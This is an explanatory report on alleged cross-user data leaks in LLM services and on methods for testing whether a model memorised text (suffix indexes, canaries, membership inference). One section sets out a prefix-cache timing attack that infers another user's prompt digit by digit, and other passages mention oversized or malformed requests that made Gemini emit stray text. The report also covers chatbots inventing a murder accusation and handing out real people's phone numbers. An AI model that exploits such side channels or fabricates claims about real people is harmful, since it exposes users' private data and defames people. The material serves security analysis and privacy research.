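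In April 2026, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* (Zyz3366, 2026) described what sounded like a much more serious problem. As a model works through a text, vLLM stores intermediate results for each token in blocks of memory to avoid recalculating them. The user Zyz3366 claimed that vLLM reused these blocks without clearing them, so one user's conversation could influence another's reply or appear in it word for word. According to the report, this required several requests at once but no unusual settings.

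Zyz3366's evidence in the submission was that affected requests gave completely different outputs across runs at temperature zero, where Zyz3366 expected identical outputs. Zyz3366 reported this in ten out of ten runs.

OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks the flaw as disputed and includes a third party's alternative explanation. vLLM groups requests by arrival time, and different groupings can make the GPU add numbers in a different order. Because computers round as they add, the totals can differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token may then change too. vLLM has a setting that prevents this for users who need identical outputs.

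Both explanations predict that the same prompt will produce different outputs on different runs, so the ten runs can't be used to choose between them. A recognisable passage from another request would be much stronger evidence of a leak. According to the database, the proposed patch didn't fix the problem, which counts somewhat against the original diagnosis, though a patch can fail for other reasons.

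### Inferring another user's prompt from response times

Some attacks reveal another user's text through response times, without the model outputting that text. Many services save the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, so the model can reuse them and reply sooner when a later prompt begins with the same words. Promptfoo's *LLM Prefix Cache Reconstruction* explains how an attacker can exploit this when customers share a cache. The attacker sends a guess and measures the time until the first token arrives. A fast response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

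The attacker can then extend the guess a little at a time. Suppose a known sentence ends in an unknown four-digit code. Guessing the whole code at once could take 10,000 attempts. If the cache reveals each correct digit separately, the attacker needs at most 10 attempts per digit, or 40 in total. Real attacks need more because response times vary for other reasons, and some caches match only larger blocks of text.

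Researchers presented attacks of this kind at a security conference in 2025. The attacks require no access beyond the ability to send requests and measure the delay, according to tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026). The privacy risk is real, but it can't explain an unexpected letter in a chat, because the attacker has to guess the words and learns only whether the guess was right. A service can reduce the risk by letting each customer reuse cached results only from that customer's own requests.

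### The ChatGPT bug-bounty case of 2026

In August 2026, a report of a suspected cross-user leak in ChatGPT became public on Bugcrowd, a site through which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026), an independent security researcher, says that during ordinary use ChatGPT gave him detailed information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. He says it was another user's health data.

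The first reviewer closed Uzonyi's report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a related report, which the platform marked as a duplicate, and then a third with "URGENT" in its title. The original report was reopened after a broader internal review found a real technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, and the report received a P1 (critical) rating and a $2,000 reward.

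In the abstract of his account, Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic and belonged to another user. In the section on the history of the case, he writes that OpenAI did not confirm either point, or that the output contained personal or health information. The passages may disagree because the document is a draft, which still carries a warning against publication. The table separates Uzonyi's claims from the position he records for OpenAI.

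| Question | Uzonyi | OpenAI, as Uzonyi records it |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT produce unexpected text? | Yes | Yes, and it appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to the conversation |
| Was there a technical fault? | Yes | Yes, and OpenAI fixed it |
| Did the text contain another user's data? | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Did it contain health records? | Yes | Not confirmed |
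| What caused it? | Two untested hypotheses | No published explanation |

The rating and the payment are good evidence that OpenAI found a serious flaw. They make a real leak more likely, but they don't show where this text came from. A technical fault can also lead to fabrication, as in requilence's case, where OpenAI said the model had received an empty input and invented a reply. Without an explanation of the fault in Uzonyi's case, outsiders can't rule out something similar.

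The first reviewer's failure to reproduce the output wasn't good evidence of fabrication either. Many cross-user faults depend on what other customers are doing at the same moment. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, someone who repeats the prompt 100 times still has a 99% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Invented text can also be hard to reproduce, because the model may sample different words each time.

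Uzonyi offers two possible causes. A cache may have mixed up two sessions and put one user's text into another's prompt, or a document search may have failed to limit its results to the right user. The second would fit his description of the output as structured data from an uploaded file. But he had no access to OpenAI's systems and ran no controlled tests to distinguish the two. He also acknowledges that "prompt injection" in the report's title is misleading, because he did not try to manipulate the model.

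Uzonyi could see the text itself, including its diagnostic details, file structure and specific dates. He argues that a language model would be unlikely to invent such a coherent set of details, so reviewers who see them should check the company's records before closing a report.

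## The argument that the content is too specific to be invented

People who receive a strange reply often conclude that it is too specific for a model to have made up. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The text is detailed and coherent, like a real document or an answer to a real question.
2. A model would not invent such a text.
3. A web search doesn't find the text, so the model didn't memorise it.
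4. The text is therefore somebody's private data.

In a cautious version of the argument, like Uzonyi's in the ChatGPT bug-bounty case, the details are only a reason for the company to check its records. This is sensible because checking takes little effort and a missed leak can do serious harm. In the full argument, the details themselves count as proof.

### Whether a model would invent it

The first premise is usually true. The second is appealing because a human forger has to make up every name and date, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. Detail in a letter is therefore some evidence that the letter is genuine.

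Adding detail takes a language model almost no extra computation. An exact sum of money takes about as many tokens as "a large amount", and because real invoices contain exact sums, a model writing an invoice is more likely to produce a precise figure than a vague one. In the Magpie experiment, a model wrote millions of realistic user messages with no users involved. Claude Opus 5's invented question about mooncakes included the grandmother's age.

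*What Claude Saw Below* reports that some of the Opus 5 replies looked like internal Anthropic letters addressed to "Dario and Amanda". Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, but his name is public, so a model can use it in an invented letter. Nicholls argues that messages in a user's voice don't require a leak either, because the model saw many examples of them in post-training. This is a good reply to the claim that only a leak could produce such text, though it doesn't rule out a leak.

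When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it reportedly answered that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year sentence. The crime was invented, but according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*, the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and genders of his children.

The replies that people report are also a biased sample. If one invented reply in a thousand would convince a careful reader, a fault that produces 100,000 invented replies will produce about 100 convincing ones. Those are the most likely to reach a security team or a blog.

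*Training Data Vomit* (2026), an article posted on Hugging Face in June, makes the boldest claim for the second premise. It reports that an oversized request made Gemini, inside Google Search, produce website code, machine-learning data and a personal blog post about struggling with daily tasks. It flatly denies that models hallucinate well-structured application code or cohesive, specific journal entries.

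Models write working code on request, so that claim is wrong about code. The article prints code for a button that opens a "billing" tab, with colours for light and dark mode, and many websites have one. As for journal entries, the Opus 5 replies included several confessions that Nicholls knew to be false.

The article's conclusion could still be right for some of the text, since repetitive prompts did make ChatGPT output memorised text in 2023. But the researchers in that study matched the output against a large collection of web pages, and the article describes no such comparison. The author also confuses two possible origins, attributing the text to memorised data in one place and to a failure to keep users' data apart in another. Part of the article is satire, and the author used Gemini to help write it. The author reports repeating the behaviour in dozens of sessions, which is reasonable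 evidence that something odd happened, but not of where the text came from.

### What a failed search leaves open

Searching for the exact phrase is a sensible first step, because a match on an old web page can settle the question in seconds. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, because even passages from published books can be missing from large collections of web text.

Some details that look private are public in places few people would think to check. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for his own number and receiving one he had used for many years. He traced it to a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. ChatGPT may have found the file by searching the web during the chat, in which case the number came from the context window rather than the weights. Someone else who saw the same output would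 have had good reason to suspect a leak of customer records.

The argument also leaves out context disclosure. In the forum thread *Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, a developer reports that when a speech model received only breathing, short noises or background sound, it often output all or part of the last sentence of its prompt, the text the developer had supplied with the audio. That sentence was real, and a web search might well not have found it, but it was the developer's own text.

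### The transcription report of July 2025

In July 2025, a security researcher publicly warned that OpenAI was showing people replies meant for other users. The researcher had sent recordings close to the 1,500-second (25-minute) limit to gpt-4o-transcribe, a related model that turns speech into text. The service returned text of varying length, in different languages and on unrelated subjects, instead of a transcript or an error.

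The researcher gave these reasons for thinking that the text was real:

- The replies began like answers to a question, sometimes referred to the question, and stayed on the subject.
- One was a financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan. The company exists, and the researcher said the figures were accurate.
- ChatGPT, asked for the same analysis without web search, said it had no such financial statements in its training data. The researcher took this as proof that the text came from another customer's session, in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

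Readers who discussed the warning online asked how anyone could know the figures were right. If they matched a public source, a model might have learned them there, and if no public source contained them, the researcher had nothing to compare them with. The company could have confirmed private figures, but the researcher didn't mention asking it.

ChatGPT's denial was weak evidence too. A model's weights contain no list of training documents, so it can't look up whether a company's accounts were in its training data. The researcher had also questioned ChatGPT, not the transcription model that produced the text. Even the right model can fail to repeat what it has memorised, as gpt-3.5-turbo usually did in the 2023 study.

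Models are unreliable about themselves in other ways. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing them the exact test questions raised the figure to 0.24, but asking the same question about AI agents in general gave a similar figure, 0.28. The study didn't cover training data, so it is only indirect evidence for distrusting ChatGPT's denial.

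Even a true denial wouldn't have helped the researcher's argument, because a model with no figures for a company can still make some up.

OpenAI's security team replied the day after the public warning. Before the model processes a recording, software converts it to tokens, and two recordings of the same length can produce different numbers of tokens. If the number of tokens exceeded a limit, a bug discarded the entire recording and the model received a blank query. OpenAI said the replies contained no other user's output.

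The company explained that the model then picks one random token, then another influenced by the first, and so on. The possible tokens are not all equally likely, because the model samples from the probabilities it learned in training, and these favour the openings of real texts.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a reply to a blank query has a 6% chance of starting with "The", a 3% chance of starting with "Sure" and a 1% chance of starting with a Russian word. If a reply starts in Russian and the next few tokens form a heading such as "Financial analysis", a company name and a set of ratios become likely to follow. This explains why the replies come in different languages and why each one is coherent.

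The researcher accepted the explanation and withdrew the claim. Most of the financial figures turned out to be round numbers, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000, and the ones the researcher spot-checked didn't match public filings or press reports.

Those wrong figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a leaked ChatGPT reply to another customer could also have contained invented figures. OpenAI's account is more convincing because it explains why the trouble began near the length limit, and because open models also write coherent text from nearly empty prompts. OpenAI hasn't published the logs, so outsiders can't verify its claim that no customer had requested the Kazakh report.

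*Training Data Vomit* also treats an apparent fix as evidence of a leak. Google closed the author's report as "Intended Behavior", but the request later stopped working. The author concluded that Google had secretly fixed a leak, reasoning that "the patch defines the bug". But OpenAI also fixed its transcription bug, which by its account produced only invented text. A fix is evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't show where the output came from. The author also only inferred that Google had made a fix, and a request can stop working after any change to the model or the software.

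### hCaptcha's Gemini notebook

A case from Google's Gemini API is harder to settle. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) reproduces text that the company's researchers received after deliberately causing an error, but doesn't publish the trigger. The text is part of a Jupyter notebook, a document that alternates cells of code with their output. The code in this one trains several programs to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

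The researchers had sent nothing about coding or machine learning, so they expected any hallucination to be about something else. They also thought their method could plausibly trigger a memory fault, and a web search found no match for the interesting parts.

The researchers' first reason depends on what reached the model. If the error left the model with a blank or broken input, as in OpenAI's case, the subject of their prompts would have had no effect. Models given almost no input often write code, as the GPT-OSS models did. If the prompts arrived intact, a notebook about film reviews is a much stranger reply. Without the trigger, outsiders can't tell which happened.

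The parts of the notebook don't all point to the same origin.

| Part of the notebook | Likely origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 positive and 25,000 negative reviews, with the first words of five | Copied | They match a public set of IMDB reviews common in tutorials |
| 40,000 reviews for training | Unclear | Anyone who sets aside a fifth of 50,000 gets this number |
| An import from `sklearn.naive_identity_matrix` | Invented or miscopied | The module doesn't exist; the real one is `sklearn.naive_bayes` |
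| An array of 40,000 by 146,144 numbers | Unclear | It would need about 47 GB of memory |
| A Windows folder with a person's first name | Unclear | It could be a customer's, but public notebooks show such folders too |
| Advice on viewing the notebook on GitHub | Copied | The scikit-learn library prints this message automatically |

hCaptcha published a list of reasons to think that the notebook was invented, drawn up partly by a language model. One is the size of the array. It has 40,000 × 146,144 = 5,845,760,000 entries, and at 8 bytes each they take up 46.8 GB. Most computers would fail to create it, yet the notebook prints its dimensions and mentions a memory limit only later, when it trains a program on the data. The list calls this order very unlikely.

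It is unlikely on a laptop, but a workstation with 64 GB could hold this array and the smaller test array (11.7 GB), then run out of memory when the training step made a copy.

Another item on the list is about stemming, which reduces words to a root, so "reviewers" becomes "review". The notebook splits each review into a list of words before stemming them, but its stemming function can't process a list. The code should have failed, yet the next table shows stemmed reviews.

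The notebook's author may have skipped two cells, the one that splits the reviews and an earlier one that removes common words, which would explain the output. Both cells have a comment saying they take a "huge amount of time". If both were skipped, the stemming would have worked and the common words would still be there, as they are in the first stemmed review, which begins "one of the other review ha mention that after".

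The tables also cut off the reviews where real software would. The notebook shows five reviews before stemming and the same five after it, and each of the ten excerpts has exactly 46 characters followed by three dots. Pandas, the library that makes these tables, shortens long text this way by default. A model that writes in tokens is unlikely to produce the same character count ten times by chance, but it could do so by copying. The stemmed table therefore probably reproduces the output of a program that somebody ran.

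Several of the other contradictions would disappear if part of the notebook were missing. The message about GitHub runs into the end of a warning about logistic regression, a method that appears nowhere else. The next cell uses a random forest that no visible cell has successfully trained. Text missing between the message and the warning could have included the code for both methods. The published text also begins after the reviews have been loaded, so the numpy import that the list reports as missing could have come earlier.

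The list also counts a comment without the `#` that Python requires as a syntax error. Throughout the notebook, comments on their own line lack the `#`, while comments that follow code on the same line still have it. This pattern looks more like damage from converting the file than a series of mistakes.

hCaptcha's reasons against invention are similar: someone may have edited cells after running them, merged several runs or typed "memory limit error" as a note. But these don't explain the nonexistent module very well, because a person would have little reason to replace "bayes" with "identity_matrix". A model that recites a real notebook imperfectly might make that substitution.

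Much of the text therefore looks like a damaged copy of a real notebook, but the same details would appear whether the model had memorised a public notebook or received another customer's. Training data would be expected to include exercises on a famous dataset, and hCaptcha's failure to find this one on the web is only weak evidence that it wasn't there. Google couldn't reproduce the output and eventually concluded that it might be a hallucination. hCaptcha agrees that it might be, but points out that Google could check whether any user had sent such a long, unique prompt.

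### Errors and failed repeats

Errors in a text don't show that it was invented, as some people infer, because real notebooks are full of errors. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports a study of 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub in which only 20% could be rerun without an error and 4% gave the original results. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) cites similar figures of 24% and 4%. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) found that 7.61% of notebooks from biomedical papers ran without errors and 5.56% gave identical results.

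These figures don't account for every error in the Gemini notebook. A notebook can fail because the person rerunning it lacks a library or a data file, but that wouldn't explain a module that has never existed. Cell order is a closer comparison. When researchers extended the GitHub study and tried different orders, the share of notebooks that reproduced their results rose from 4.90% to 15.04%, so some real notebooks evidently make sense only in a different order from the one on the page.

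A reply that nobody can reproduce may still be leaked data, although people also commonly infer that it must be invented. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that its Vertex AI service, which runs many companies' models, was sending some responses to the wrong recipients. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), internal proxies, which are servers that pass requests along, mishandled requests with a particular technical header, so a response meant for one request could go to the next. The fault affected Claude and other outside models when they sent their replies piece by piece. It did not affect Gemini, so it can't explain hCaptcha's notebook.

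A Vertex customer who received one of these misrouted responses would have seen a coherent answer to a question they hadn't asked, which is how the transcription researcher described the blank-query replies. The Vertex responses came from a real leak between users, while OpenAI says the blank-query replies were invented. Repeating the prompt might not have helped the Vertex customer, because the fault depended on other requests passing through the same connection. After Google finished the repairs on 28 September, the fault could no longer misroute responses.

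### Weighing the evidence with numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence under one explanation, divided by its probability under the other:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | leak) ÷ P(evidence | invention)

Suppose someone gives a strange reply a 1% chance of being a leak, or odds of 1 to 99, before reading it closely. "Leak" here includes memorised text, context disclosure and another customer's data. The person then finds the text plausible. If 95% of leaked texts and 80% of invented ones would seem plausible, this finding multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. The odds become 1.19 to 99, which is a probability of about 1.2%.

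The table applies the same calculation to other evidence, starting from 1% each time. All of the probabilities are assumptions.

| Evidence | If leaked | If invented | Ratio | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is plausible | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 1.2% |
| The text contains errors | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 0.6% |
| Nobody can reproduce it | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 1.1% |
| It gives a named person's private nine-digit account number correctly | 90% | 1 in a billion | 900 million | Over 99.9999% |

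Someone who finds the specificity argument convincing would dispute the 80% in the first row. If only 1% of invented texts were that plausible, the ratio would be 95 and the probability of a leak would rise to about 49%. So the dispute is largely about how often models write convincing text with nothing to base it on. Magpie and the replies to blank prompts suggest that they do so very often, and reporting only the most striking replies raises the figure further.

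The last row is different because a model has almost no way to guess the number. Even if it guessed a thousand times better than chance, the probability of a leak would be about 99.99%. The leak could still have come from either the training data or the user's own saved memory.

The number also has to match the account of the person named in the text. If a bank instead compares it with all of its 10 million accounts, an invented nine-digit number will match one of them 1% of the time. The ratio then drops to 90 and the probability of a leak to about 48%.

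If 40% of a country's possible mobile numbers are in use, a made-up mobile number will reach a real person four times in ten. A Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected calls and messages between August and October 2026. Most of those that could be traced came from people to whom Gemini had given his number as a business contact. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that a Google search for the number found nothing. One researcher thought the number might once have appeared on commercial web pages. Another thought the model had made it up and kept generating it because models don't generate all digits with equal probability. Google also suggested that the number was hallucinated.

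In Israel, Gemini told a stranger to contact the payment app Paybox on WhatsApp and gave the private number of Daniel Abraham, a software developer with no connection to the company. Guo reports in *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* that Paybox doesn't offer support on WhatsApp. When Abraham asked Gemini the same question, it gave him someone else's number. Both numbers were real, but neither belonged to Paybox, so neither would count as a match in the last row of the table.

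## Testing whether text was memorised

A web search could not settle whether Gemini had learned the Spanish engineer's phone number in training, because search engines cover today's web, not the model's training data. Someone with access to that data can look for the number there, but anyone else has to test the model instead.

### Searching the training data

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index first. One kind, a suffix array, lists a text's suffixes in alphabetical order. A suffix is everything from one position in the text to its end, so "to be or not to be" has six suffixes, one starting at each word. The two that begin with "to be" are next to each other in the list. A program can then find a phrase by checking the middle of the list, ruling out one half, and repeating with the other half. With 4.6 trillion positions,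 this takes about 42 steps.

An n-gram index instead stores every run of n words or tokens, often as short fingerprints. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used fingerprints to check that their test documents were new to a model. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of its training data for shared runs of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 test documents that contained one.

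*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool built on a suffix array. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The tool finds the longest phrases in a finished reply that also occur in that data, including the post-training conversations. It keeps the long and unusual ones and shows up to ten source documents for each. Processing an average reply of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

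A match in OLMoTrace does not necessarily mean that the model copied the text. In a Tolkien-style story, the tool highlighted "I'm going on an adventure" and showed hobbit fan fiction containing the phrase. The model could have learned such a common phrase from many pages, or put it together itself. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output.

The tool also ends every match at the end of a sentence, so a copied letter would appear as several separate matches. Evidence of copying would be a single document that contains sentence after sentence of the reply in the same order.

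If a complete index contains no match, the model did not see that exact wording in training. It may still have seen a slightly altered version, and the text could have come from the context window or from another user.

Anyone can run this search for OLMo on the institute's website. Only the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can run it for those models, because outsiders don't have the training data. Outsiders could get the equipment and software, since the OLMo index runs on a single server with 40 terabytes of disks and the core code is free to use.

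### How long a match should be

A short match may be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum match length as 50 tokens, or about 37 English words.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter matches by giving an OLMo model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checking whether it wrote the next 10 tokens correctly. It was correct for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction.

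*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuning study, reported that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. It counted matches of five words, and this threshold is central to a dispute over the study. Cooper gives the example of "two cups on the table", a phrase a model could easily write without having read the book it appears in.

The large number of attempts makes such coincidences more likely. Taking 100 samples for each of a book's 300 excerpts gives 30,000 outputs, or roughly 100 times as much text as the book. The study compared every output with the whole book, and a phrase that matched once counted everywhere it occurred. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that kept the order of the original sentences, which may have given away some of the wording.

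Cooper isn't a neutral critic, having developed rival measures, but anyone can check these objections against the published method. They don't affect the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words and which Cooper accepts as genuine. The study didn't run the same procedure on books the models had never seen, so nobody can say how much of the 85–90% is coincidence.

A long threshold can miss copied text, because one changed word can split a match in two. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this using code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. It did much worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because the new names split the code into short pieces that many programs share.

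The Gemini notebook that hCaptcha received imports a nonexistent module, `sklearn.naive_identity_matrix`, so a search for the whole cell would fail even if the original notebook were in Google's training data. A search for the lines around that import might succeed. It therefore makes sense to search for several separate pieces of a suspicious text.

A web search is a poor substitute for these tests. Search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit, whereas an index of the training data can return every match. Pages also disappear after a developer has copied them, and some training data, such as conversations written for post-training, may never have been online. So failing to find a text online is weak evidence that the model didn't memorise it. Finding a match isn't conclusive either, because the page may be newer than the model or may contain text that the same model wrote for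 someone else.

### Completing a text from its opening

Someone who has a text but not the training data can test whether a model memorised the text by giving it the opening and comparing its continuation with the original. This test needs only a chat box. A more sensitive version calculates the probability the model assigns to the original continuation, which requires the model's weights or a service that reports token probabilities.

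The tester also needs the original text. A user who asks for message -3 and receives a letter has only the model's output. If the user pastes in the first half and gets the same second half back, that suggests the model produces this letter consistently, but it could do the same with an invented letter. The test is more useful to someone who recognises the letter as their own or has found a possible source.

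A correct continuation is weak evidence of memorisation unless the model does worse on text it can't have seen. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which they gave a chat model passages and told it to repeat them. The model repeated 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others equally often. It was copying from the prompt, so its success with the training passages was no evidence of memorisation.

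A test for memorisation can give a positive result for text the model never saw. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and it works on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues also found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, although it may well have done so.

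Their remedy is to score the suspected text and a set of matched controls in the same way. For a pre-cutoff Wikipedia article, the controls could be articles from after the cutoff, with the same format and length. The test then calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

With 99 controls, a text that scores higher than all of them gets p = 1/100. If the tester calls a text memorised only when p is 1% or less, they will misclassify an unseen text at most 1% of the time. With 19 controls, p can't fall below 5%, however high the text scores.

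This guarantee holds only if the controls resemble the suspected text in every way except that the model wasn't trained on them, and perfect controls are hard to find. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* used a book from 2025 as a control for Llama models with an earlier training cutoff. According to the study, even a new book can quote old text that the model has seen.

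For a single long document, such as a novel, Cooper and colleagues compare its passages with those of one matched book. With Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token continuation counted as memorised if its probability exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore count as memorised, though no one could sample the model often enough to see it. They call memorised text "extractable" only if it is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

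A successful test shows only that the model memorised the passage tested. When Ahmed and colleagues recovered long blocks of books from commercial models, they claimed only that those blocks had been in the training data, except in a few cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the whole book. Similarly, recovering a standard paragraph from a letter wouldn't show that the model had seen the name and account number below it.

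A model can fail to reproduce text it was trained on, so a failure is not evidence that the text was absent from training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make a Llama model write out *Sandman Slim*, a novel known to be in its training data. The procedure had worked on the first Harry Potter book, but this time the model wrote various plausible stories of its own. Chat training can also hide memorised text, as it did with gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023.

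### Planting canaries

A canary is a unique random string that someone plants in training data to find out later whether a model learned it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed how to test for this even when the model doesn't write the canary unprompted.

Researchers trained a small model on financial news and one extra sentence, "The random number is 281265017". They then calculated the probability the model assigned to this sentence and to every version with a different nine-digit number. The planted number was the most probable. It was about 15 times as probable as the next, which differed from it by one digit.

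They measure the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow 10⁹ candidates, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. At rank 1, the second term is log₂(1) = 0, so the exposure is about 29.9 bits, the maximum for this canary. Each doubling of the rank lowers the exposure by one bit.

A canary could also rank high by luck. If someone chose it at random and the model never saw it, the chance that it ranks among the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. This holds however the model ranks the candidates, because only k of them can be in the top k and the canary is equally likely to be any of the N. The table applies this bound to nine digits.

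| Rank of the canary | Exposure (bits) | Chance of ranking this high without training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 500 million | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

A tester can rank a billion candidates, but longer strings have too many to rank, so the tester can compare the canary with a random sample of them instead. If one in 1,000 sampled candidates is at least as probable as the canary, the exposure is about 10 bits. Exposure depends on the number of candidates, so a score of 10 doesn't mean the same thing for a four-word canary as for a nine-digit one.

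Users may not see a canary even if its exposure is high. In the experiment with the nine digits, the planted number began with 2, but the most likely first digit was 0, so picking the most likely digit at each step would have produced a different number. In a similar experiment, the model completed a planted social security number once it had the first two to four digits.

Google used the method to test Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Canaries that were very rare in the data left no measurable trace. One that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which was too low for Carlini and colleagues to extract it.

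Low exposure therefore shows that the model did not memorise the canary to any useful degree, but the canary may have been in the training data. Measuring exposure is still more sensitive than waiting for the model to output the canary. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) puts secret codes into fine-tuning data and compares the probability of the true code with that of others. This can detect a slight rise in probability even when the model never writes the code.

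Anyone who publishes text can plant a canary, but measuring its rank requires token probabilities. The canary also has to be in place before training, so this method can't help with a letter that a model has already produced. A user also can't take a reference number from that letter and rank it as if it were a canary. The model generated those digits because they were probable, so they would rank well even if they were invented.

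### Membership inference

Most texts contain no canary. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether an ordinary text was in its training data. The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text of n tokens:

loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] ÷ n

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains that training reduces a model's loss on its training data, so a text with a low loss is more likely to have been in that data. The tester picks a threshold and classifies any text with a loss below it as training data.

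The trouble is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. A list of the days of the week will have a low loss whether or not that particular list was in the data. Two other scores try to correct for this:

- **Compression ratio.** The tester divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so this partly cancels the advantage it has for being repetitive.
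- **Reference model.** The tester subtracts the model's loss from the loss of a similar model that did not train on the text. If both models find the text equally easy, the difference is zero.

Tests of these scores can be misleading when the two groups of texts come from different periods. A program that never uses the model can often tell the groups apart by looking for recent names and events. According to Banaei and colleagues, such programs did better than the best reported membership tests on several published benchmarks.

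*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoided this by using a model partway through training. It randomly sampled texts from before and after that point in the same dataset, so they differed only in whether the model had trained on them. The study measured success with AUC, the chance that a training text scores higher than an unseen one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no method scored significantly above 0.5.

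Stronger tests compare a model with many others that researchers train for the purpose. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied such a test to models of up to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Banaei and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled experiment. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B with new documents inserted. They arranged the documents in 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random to include in the training data. The institute's own version of the model was a near-perfect reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced passages. The table gives the results for previously unseen documents that appeared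 once in the repeated training.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Compression ratio | 0.517 |
| Loss | 0.519 |
| Reference: the model before this stage of training | 0.603 |
| Reference: the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Reference: the near-perfect match | 0.767 |

Training on a document once raised the probability of its tokens by only about 2% on average. This was enough to detect an effect across thousands of pairs, but not to tell whether a particular document had been in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the best reference in the table correctly flagged only 3.8% of those the model had been trained on. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

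Text is easier to detect when the model has trained on it repeatedly. The share of scientific papers detected at the same threshold rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these figures are rough because each level above one exposure had only about 100 pairs. Combining documents also helps. With a very close reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection.

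These results come from a model with 1 billion parameters. The leading commercial systems are far larger and may memorise more. But someone testing a single letter in a commercial model usually has no close reference model, and the scores that don't need one are barely better than chance.

### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a more accurate test wouldn't solve the problem. To convince a judge, the owner of a text has to show that the test rarely flags a model that wasn't trained on that text. This requires knowing how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on the text. The owner doesn't know what data a commercial model was trained on and couldn't afford to retrain it.

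Researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of those they examine.

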